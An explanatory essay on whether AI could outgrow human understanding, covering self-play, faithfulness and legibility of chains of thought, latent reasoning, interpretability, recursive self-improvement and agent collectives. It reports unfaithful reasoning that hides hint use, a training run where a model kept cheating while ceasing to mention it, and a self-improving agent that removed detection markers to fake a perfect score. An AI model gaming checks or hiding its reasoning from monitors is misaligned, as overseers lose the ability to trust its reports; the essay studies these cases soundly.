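AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing a single human game. Its training repeated a short cycle:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses these guesses to explore promising lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until it ends.
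4. The training program adjusts the network so that its first choices move closer to what the search preferred, and its estimates closer to how the game actually turned out.

The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from. People supplied the rules of the game and the learning method, but didn't tell the system what good play looks like.

An experiment that DeepMind published in 2017 shows how this can lead away from human ideas. The researchers trained one network to predict the moves of Go professionals and let another, AlphaGo Zero, learn only from its own games. The first network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was much better at winning and overtook it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations of its own. Human beginners learn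 early on to recognise a "ladder", a zigzag chase that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned this only late in its training.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from rewards, want to extend this approach far beyond games. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that imitating people can't take a machine much beyond what people know. They expect future systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years. The rewards would be based on measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate, exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

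Silver and Sutton apply the same argument to reasoning. A machine that had learned to imitate human thought five thousand years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one that learned three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Each would have needed contact with the world to find out where the people it imitated were wrong. They also think human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and expect machines to find more efficient ones. They acknowledge that this could make the machines harder to interpret.

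This is the most direct argument that training neural networks could produce ideas foreign to people. It also offers a way around the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can only recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues say that overcoming it may require machines that learn by interacting with the world.

The method is easier to apply to Go than it would be elsewhere, because the rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days. In fields such as medicine, where a machine has to wait for real experiments, Genewein and colleagues expect that those experiments might limit how fast it discovers new concepts. People may also be able to learn a machine's new ideas, as grandmasters did when they studied some of AlphaZero's chess ideas.

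### Whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted

Unlike AlphaZero, language models do much of their reasoning in words. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Writing this text helps because the network performs only a limited amount of computation for each word. Each word becomes part of the model's next input, so the model can use the text as scratch paper and carry a long calculation through hundreds of short steps.

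This is lucky for people who want to follow the model's reasoning, but the text helps them only if it is legible, meaning that a reader can understand it, and faithful, meaning that it describes what really led to the answer. Training a model to give correct answers does not guarantee that its text will be either.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged this in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have found a plausible argument for the hinted answer with no mention of the hint.

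Another test is to interfere with the text of a model's reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined the reasoning of 16 leading models one step at a time. A step counts as necessary if the answer depends on it, and sufficient if the model can recover the answer from that step alone. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained to reason using rewards, 74–88% of the steps were necessary on five of the six tasks, and hardly any single step was sufficient. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24% were necessary.

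A low score doesn't prove that the text is false. One of the tasks was to decide whether a film review is favourable, which a good model can do without writing anything down. Its explanation might be correct but play no part in producing the answer, as when a person remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 and then explains why. The high scores for o4-mini are more informative, because they suggest that a model often does rely on its written reasoning when it can't answer immediately. A special reasoning mode didn't guarantee a high score. On the film reviews, only 1.4% of the steps in Grok-4's reasoning mode were necessary, a lower share than in its ordinary mode.

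Reasoning that a model relies on can still be hard to read. In 2025 Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models and found that training with rewards often made their chains of thought illegible to both people and AI judges. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The others returned to ordinary prose for the final answer. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so some of the illegible text was useful. But when a model tried the same question several times, its less legible attempts were no more accurate. Perhaps the illegible text is partly a habit that the training rewards did not discourage.

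*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured legibility by whether a weaker model could use the text. The study collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. A weak model was given increasingly long portions of each chain, from the first few per cent to the whole text, and tried to finish the problem each time. The score is the weak model's average accuracy across these attempts. For instance, if it got 20%, 30%, 60% and 90% of its answers right after seeing a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the text, the score would be 50%.

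More accurate models tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of 12. It wrote fairly concisely and probably left out steps that it didn't need but a weaker reader did, much as experts do when they write for one another.

The trade-off between accuracy and legibility is far from strict. Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in legibility, and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both. These two models wrote long, repetitive chains of reasoning, which might tire a human reader even if they help a small model. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, so we can learn little from their results about the hardest problems, where the reasoning is most likely to become hard to follow. They also had to leave out the leading commercial models, whose developers give outsiders only summaries of the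 reasoning.

Training the written reasoning directly may not fix these problems. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model wrote about shortcuts less often but kept taking them. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

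Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in the blog *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. During training, words connected with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem had more than halved. The share of cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned cheats rose from about 11 to about 46.

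In a comparable run where the scoring system couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model could avoid the penalty either by leaving a word out of the text or by finding an honest solution to a hard problem, and leaving out a word is a much smaller adjustment.

### Reasoning without words

Some researchers want models to reason without words. When a model writes a chain of thought, each step of its computation produces a long list of numbers, called a vector, which the model must reduce to a single word before continuing. In latent reasoning, the model skips that reduction and uses the vector directly as its next input.

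The reduction discards a lot of information. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Most of that capacity may go unused, but a vector can hold several half-formed possibilities at once, whereas writing a sentence requires choosing one.

In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried latent reasoning with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They began with ordinary written reasoning and gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. On logic puzzles where the model had to plan several steps ahead and keep track of several possible routes, the version with vectors got 97% right, against 77.5% for written reasoning. On school maths problems it did worse, with 34% against 43%.

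The vectors were still partly readable. One problem was about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so the answer is 3 × 3 × 60. When the researchers converted the model's first vector into the words nearest to it, they got "180" and "9", both sensible intermediate results (3 × 60 and 3 × 3). The vector seemed to encode two ways of doing the multiplication at once.

A small model that does arithmetic has only a few ideas to encode, all of them familiar. A much larger model that had spent months learning to reason in vectors might encode ideas that no word comes close to expressing. People would then lose the only part of the computation written in human language and would have to examine the numbers, as they already do for everything a model computes between one written word and the next.

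### What interpretability can recover

Interpretability research tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. Its best-known complete success concerns a very small network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how this network had learned, only from examples with their answers, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113.

A clock illustrates the method, because it gives remainders after dividing by 12. Each hour is 30°, so adding 5 hours to 9 o'clock means adding 150° to 270°. The total is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2 o'clock. The network did something similar with sines and cosines. It then scored every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which is 1 for the correct answer and less for all the others.

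One clock doesn't separate the candidates very well, since 3 o'clock scores cos 30°, or 0.87. The network therefore used several clocks running at different speeds, known as Fourier components. Suppose a second clock turns 150° per hour. The correct answer scores 1 on this clock too, but 3 o'clock scores cos 150°, or −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and 0 for 3 o'clock.

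The researchers tested this account by editing the network. Removing the few Fourier components that the explanation relied on made the network fail, while removing the others did no harm. Nobody had designed the network to use angles or expected it to, yet the explanation fits on a page. Another group soon found that networks with a slightly different layout can learn a different method for the same sums, so an explanation of one network doesn't automatically apply to another.

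Large language models are far harder to understand. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced "circuit tracing" and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Only a few of this network's units, called features, are active at any one time, and many respond to something people can name, such as Texas. For a particular prompt, the researchers drew a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the next word. They then tested the diagram by changing the corresponding values in the original model.

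When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced those features with the ones for California partway through, the model answered Sacramento. It had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step instead of remembering that Dallas goes with Austin.

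They also looked at how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that its last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave a clear description of the method that children learn at school, adding the units and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human writing but learned a different way of doing it during training.

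The Anthropic team reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. The imitation network chose the same next word as the real model only about half the time. Understanding one diagram took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each diagram explains the choice of a single token, which is a word or part of one. One of the models that Roytburg and colleagues tested averaged 5,716 tokens of reasoning per problem. At three hours per token, explaining reasoning of that length would take a person more than eight years of full-time work.

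Optimists can reply that people don't need an explanation of every token, and that AI systems can do much of the work. The examples also give some reason to think that networks often learn concepts people can recognise, such as angles or the state of Texas, without being specifically trained to. Later in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027.

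That goal does not require a full explanation, just as a doctor can detect an infection from a fever without knowing which bacterium caused it. In the same year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that simple detectors were better at spotting harmful requests than the more explanatory features it had been studying, and moved some of its effort to other work. Useful detection may therefore develop separately from understanding.

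Park, writing in July 2026, is more sceptical. Researchers have found circuits and features, but he calls these fragments and says there is still no systematic theory of how large networks form concepts or why some abilities appear abruptly. The published examples may also give too favourable an impression, since researchers write about the cases they managed to explain. Explaining a quarter of prompts is a respectable start for a new method, but what happens in the other three quarters could be similar or quite different.

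He also draws a lesson from the network that added with angles, which researchers could decode only because they already knew Fourier's mathematics from the early 19th century. Someone from the 17th century with the same list of weights would have seen waves in the numbers but might not have known what they were for. Today's researchers would be in the same position if a network found a useful structure unknown to mathematics. They could still change the weights and watch what happened, but they would have to invent the mathematics before they could explain how the network worked.

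## Building machines that design better machines

Engineers choose how to train a neural network, even though they can't follow how the resulting network works. In 1965 I. J. Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would take over the design of all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People might then understand neither the machines nor the methods that produced them.

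### Good's argument

Good's case for an "intelligence explosion" has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than any human at designing machines.
2. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
3. That machine is a better designer still, so the process repeats, and machines leave human intelligence far behind.

Good doesn't state the second step, but the argument needs it. It is reasonable as long as the first machine leaves room for improvement. The last step is weaker, because a series of improvements can go on forever and still add up to very little. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale, the second scores half a point more, the third a quarter of a point more than the second, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none reaches 2. The argument also leaves out time. If the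 first redesign took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns would take more than a thousand years.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which assumes that people would understand what it told them.

### When growth becomes an explosion

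A simple equation shows what the argument leaves open. Let I be a system's intelligence, on a scale where it starts at 1, and let t be time. Suppose that

dI/dt = I^p

The left side is the speed at which I rises. The exponent p sets how strongly a more intelligent system speeds up its own improvement.

| p | Solution | I at t = 0.5 | I at t = 0.9 | I at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 36 |
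| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 2.46 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | none, since I becomes infinite at t = 1 |

For p = 2, dividing both sides by I² and integrating from the start gives 1 − 1/I = t, so I = 1/(1 − t). The system takes half a unit of time to double from 1 to 2, a quarter from 2 to 4, an eighth from 4 to 8, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it happens whenever p is above 1. If p is 1.01, though, I takes 100 units of time to become infinite.

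Two opposing effects determine p. A more intelligent system does research faster, but the improvements that remain may be harder to find. Suppose research speed is proportional to I, and each further 1% improvement takes work proportional to I^b. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to I/I^b, so p is 2 − b. If improvements never get harder, b is 0 and p is 2. If they get harder exactly as fast as the system speeds up, b is 1, p is 1, and growth is exponential. If they get harder even faster, p falls below 1 and the percentage growth rate declines.

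No real system could follow the p = 2 curve for long. If the unit of time is a year, doubling from 8 to 16 takes 23 days. Training a large model often takes longer, so if every doubling requires a new training run, the formula fails after about three doublings. At an intelligence of a million, the next doubling would have to take 16 seconds.

Genewein and colleagues trace the idea of hyperbolic growth in self-improving AI to Ray Solomonoff, who discussed it in 1985. They note that growth in finite natural systems typically follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before it could become infinite. Nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. Even if AI levelled off at a thousand times the human level, it would still be far more capable than people.

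The result also depends on what the variable I measures. For p = 2, a test scored as 1 − 1/I would show the system improving at a constant rate. A prediction that intelligence will explode therefore means little until someone ties I to something measurable, such as the speed of research.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) describes a program designed to understand, modify and improve itself. It would not need to match humans at first. The process would go roughly like this:

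1. Programmers write a first version and include a description of what each part is for.
2. The program looks for a part that it can improve and works out a change.
3. It rewrites that part. If it chose well, it is now slightly better at thinking, and so at redesigning itself.
4. It examines itself again and may find changes that it couldn't have found before.

The hard part of self-improvement is getting better at finding improvements. An optimising compiler, which translates programs into a form that runs faster, can be applied to its own code. It then runs faster but makes the same changes as before, so applying it a second time achieves nothing. Yudkowsky described what a seed AI would have to do, but nobody knew how to write one.

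People would have a seed AI's complete source code, and they could read the first version because they wrote it. Later versions might be much harder to read, since the program would have no reason to keep its code readable for humans unless the programmers required that of every change.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help:

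1. Designers give the machine a starting program for solving problems and a goal, in the form of a score to maximise.
2. They write axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its goal and its own software.
3. While the starting program works on its problems, another program searches systematically through the proofs that follow from these axioms.
4. If the search finds a proof that switching to a certain new program now would give a higher expected score than continuing to search, the machine switches.

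For example, suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A new program would earn three points an hour but take ten hours to install, so it would earn 2,970 points instead of 1,000. The machine must still prove that installing it now is better than waiting, because its search might soon find something better. The new program can replace any part of the machine, including the search for proofs.

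People could read the axioms, the goal and the proof behind each change, and a proof assistant could check the proofs. But a proof that the new program will score higher might not show how the program works, and it could be millions of lines long.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine that does useful work. AI systems have become far better at finding proofs since 2003, which removes part of the difficulty. Someone would still have to write axioms about the world that imply, say, that a new training method will produce a better medical adviser. If those axioms were wrong, the machine could construct a valid proof that a harmful change was an improvement.

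### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing in 2025. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent, which means a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. It works on its own code in a repeating cycle:

1. It keeps an archive of working versions of itself, which begins with just one.
2. It picks a version from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
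3. A language model studies the tasks that this version failed and suggests an improvement.
4. The chosen version edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
5. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The first version solved 20% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Like de Garis's genetic algorithms, the method needs only a score for each candidate, but its changes come from a language model instead of being random.

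All the gains came from changes to the code around the language model, such as better tools for editing files and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them. The model's weights never changed. People could therefore read every change as ordinary code, although the model that wrote it was as opaque as before.

Being able to read the changes proved useful. In one experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought it had solved the problem.

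### Trusting a successor that it cannot predict

A machine that designs a smarter successor is in the same position as a person facing a smarter machine. Because of Vingean uncertainty, it can't predict exactly what the successor will do, so it can't check each action in advance. Instead, it has to establish that the successor will act well without working out what its actions will be. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015) call this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection".

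One obvious approach is to build a successor that acts only when it has proved that the action is safe. The parent doesn't know what the successor will do, but it can reason that any action the successor takes will have been proved safe, and so will be safe. However, if the parent also relies only on proofs, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove, in general, that its own proofs are trustworthy. Löb showed that, for any statement S, if a system with basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A system that could prove its own proofs trustworthy for every statement could do so for "0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

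Fallenstein and Soares call the consequence the "Löbian obstacle". If parent and successor use the same axioms, the parent can trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the parent could already prove the action safe. The parent would have to check every action in advance, so it couldn't use the successor's greater intelligence. A Gödel machine faces this obstacle when its replacement would keep searching for proofs from the same axioms.

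The parent can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms. But that successor must then give its own successor even weaker axioms, so a chain that starts with ten levels of strength runs out after ten generations. Looser rules for trust can fail in the opposite way. For example, a series of machines may have to press a button at some point. If each one proves that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, and so leaves the job to the successor, no machine ever presses it.

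The obstacle applies to machines that require proof. People trust arithmetic without having proved its consistency without assuming anything, and researchers have since found ways for a machine that reasons with probabilities to have a limited kind of trust in its future conclusions. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the obstacle completely by relying on test scores, but a score covers only the tasks in the test, so it can't give the parent machine general assurance about its successor.

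### How much AI research machines already do

AI companies have taken a more piecemeal approach than any of these designs. Their researchers give AI agents individual tasks, such as writing code or watching a training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

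The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the explanation may be that researchers got better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

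People still provide most of the direction. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff attributed the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

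Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure, which is a reason for caution. Claude did none of the measured types of work without human supervision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor entirely by itself, and states, "We are not there yet."

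Using more AI doesn't necessarily make research faster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the question at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check these findings.

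### Whether the process will slow down

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that growth will probably not keep accelerating for long. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. By the 2010s, chip makers needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips at the same pace. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources put into it. Computing power for chess grew exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line.

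The chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Chip density doubled about 20 times in those four decades, or a factor of a million. If the work per improvement rose 18-fold over the same period, then b in the earlier equation is about 0.21, since 1,000,000^0.21 is about 18. That would make p about 1.8, well above the threshold for hyperbolic growth. But the calculation assumes that chip research would speed up in proportion to the chips. Human researchers did not speed up that much, and even AI researchers would have to wait for factories.

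Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks challenges this assumption. Suppose that AI does 90% of research work a hundred times faster than people, while the other 10% takes as long as before. A 100-day project would then take 10 days for the slow part and 0.9 for the rest, so research would speed up about ninefold. Even infinitely fast AI could not speed it up more than tenfold. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says that computing power could become one too.

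Agents can also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) very loosely estimates that in March 2026 agents could advance the best known solutions to optimisation problems by about as much as an expert could in a month. They then got stuck until someone supplied a stronger model or better tools.

The main reply is that the slow part of the work would shrink. Genewein and colleagues accept that tasks that still need humans would become economic bottlenecks, but add that this would increase the pressure to automate them. If AI took over half of the slow 10% in the example, the maximum speed-up would double to 20. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding covers a short period and one company, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's doubts about growth continuing through many doublings.

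Bottlenecks are a strong argument against infinite growth, but a weaker one against people losing track of the research. With a ninefold speed-up, one year would produce as much research as nine years did before. Researchers could find that impossible to follow even if progress never sped up further.

### Too deep or too many

When people can no longer follow what machines design, either each design is too hard for them or there are too many designs. One way to tell is to pick a design at random and give an expert as much time as she wants to study it. If she can understand it, the problem is the number of designs.

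The best evidence so far comes from ordinary software. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Ten months later, output per developer had roughly doubled and the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

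The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, people were still commenting on about two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that no human reviewed had grown about ninefold.

Nothing in the study suggests that the code was too difficult to review. Pull requests written with AI went through no more rounds of review than others, although they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but this measure misses faults that nobody had noticed yet. As He and colleagues put it, human attention had become the bottleneck. The study covered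 business software, and code for training advanced AI may be harder to review.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with the volume of code to review, and its results don't suggest that AI reviewers solve the problem. Interviews suggested that teams may start using AI reviewers because they already have too much to review, which would hide some of the benefit.

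The numbers are much larger inside AI companies. In October, OpenAI's agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI. If checking that work took a tenth as long as doing it, each researcher would spend more than four and a half hours a day checking. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

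So far, people are losing track of AI-assisted work mainly because there is too much of it. None of these reports describes an AI-designed training method that experts studied and could not understand, though companies keep many of their methods secret. The weights of the resulting models are opaque, but they already were when humans did all the research.

Because each design may build on earlier ones, having too many to study can also make the newest too deep to understand. Suppose that AI produces a year's worth of research every month, and that an expert needs three months to learn a year's worth. After one year, the AI has produced twelve years' worth and she has learned four. She could understand any single advance if she had learned the earlier ones, but she can't follow the latest design when it appears. Three experts could keep up by dividing the material, though none of them would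 know all of it.

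## Building minds from groups of agents, copied brains or mathematical theory

Machines, like human experts, could divide up work that is too much for any one of them. Genewein and colleagues treat groups of agents as a separate route to superintelligence, one that might work even if no single machine became much cleverer than a person. Other researchers hope to copy the human brain, or start from a mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

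### Many agents working together

Suppose AI stopped improving at about the human level while computing power kept getting cheaper. Companies couldn't build smarter agents, but they could run more copies of the ones they had. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 agents would become more than 15 million in three years. If they worked together well enough, they would form what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

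A group of agents can be organised by design, with a lead agent that splits a goal into tasks, hands each task to another agent and combines the results. Human firms do this through layers of managers, because one person can supervise only a few others. If every manager oversees ten people, a firm with 10,000 workers needs four layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every worker directly, without most of these layers. This would save time, but it might also make the firm harder to follow from outside. Managers write summaries for the people above them, and an auditor can read those summaries to see what the firm is doing.

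The other way is to let agents organise themselves by buying and selling services. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that such markets may arise without anyone planning them, and that they can be more or less open to the human economy. A closed market would help stop a crash among the agents from spreading to the human economy.

Markets also select among agents. If an agent does good work cheaply, customers give it more work and its owner runs more copies. If two versions start with equal numbers and one grows 5% more than the other in every round, it will outnumber the other by about 131 to 1 after 100 rounds, without anyone having decided that it should. The agents don't have to be AGIs at the start. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI itself may first appear as a "patchwork" of lesser agents with complementary skills, much as people with different jobs make up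 a corporation.

Real groups are still far from this. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, described a project in which hundreds of agents spent nearly a week building a web browser. They wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. Cursor had first let agents of equal status choose their own tasks, with locks to stop two of them from taking the same one. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided the difficult jobs. The agents did better when Cursor made some of them planners and others workers. The line count doesn't measure the quality of the code, though, and outside programmers reported that the published version didn't compile at first.

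A programmer could read any of those files, but reading all of them at ten seconds a line would take about 70 working weeks. In that time, the agents could write 70 more browsers. This is the problem of volume again. Groups are also hard to understand because their members can affect one another in ways that nobody sees by studying them separately.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly among the agents. Without being told to, some agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. These events are easy to understand afterwards, but someone who had read only the agents' instructions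 would probably not have predicted the boycott.

People already live with systems like this, such as markets. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a shortage of tin. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Each buyer can explain her own decision, but the overall adjustment depends on facts nobody has collected in one place. Economists can still explain in outline why the price rose.

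Faster markets are harder to explain. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Computer programs made many of the trades. Although their owners could have read every line of the code, regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, which other researchers disputed. An economy of AI agents might produce such events all the time. Genewein and colleagues think such an economy could coordinate its members in ways that no participant comprehends.

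That would be a weaker kind of incomprehensibility than the phrase suggests, since human markets have it too and it doesn't require any idea that people can't form. It would become more serious if the agents exchanged vectors instead of words, as in latent reasoning. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 possible pairs, and people couldn't read even one pair's conversation.

It is also uncertain how clever a group can become. Human organisations gain from members who know different things, but many AI groups consist of copies of one model with different instructions. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's groups often gain by doing many things at once rather than by specialising. That suits work that divides into parts, but it may not help with a problem that needs one new idea.

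### Copying a brain

The idea of copying a brain avoids the question of how to organise intelligence, because evolution has already answered it. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that came out of an Oxford workshop, propose scanning a particular brain in such detail that a software model of it would behave in essentially the same way as the original. With current methods, the work would go roughly like this:

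1. Technicians preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the connections between neurons. People correct its mistakes.
3. Modellers give each type of neuron a rule for responding to its inputs.
4. A computer applies the rules over and over, and the model controls a simulated body or a robot.

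The rules can be simple. In a common one, a neuron adds the signals it receives to its charge, loses some of that charge at every step, and fires when the charge reaches a threshold. For example, if a neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one step to the next, receives 0.3 at each step and fires at 1, its charge goes 0.3, 0.57, 0.81, 1.03, so it fires on the fourth step. If it receives only 0.09 at each step, its charge never gets above 0.9 and it never fires.

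Copying a brain is attractive because it requires no theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that engineers need only the details of the brain's parts and the local rules that change them from moment to moment. Engineers could learn both and build a working copy without understanding how the parts produce thought.

Neuroscientists don't yet know which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Hormones, the cells around the neurons or particular proteins might matter. A wiring diagram usually leaves these out, and it doesn't show how strong each connection is.

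Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes inside a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

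Progress on wiring diagrams, or connectomes, has been fast for small animals:

| Nervous system | Neurons in total | Mapped so far, at the level of single connections |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | All, in about ten separate maps |
| Male fruit fly | 166,691 | All |
| Mouse | Roughly 100 million | A cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | A cubic millimetre with about 16,000 cells, of which people have fully checked 104 |

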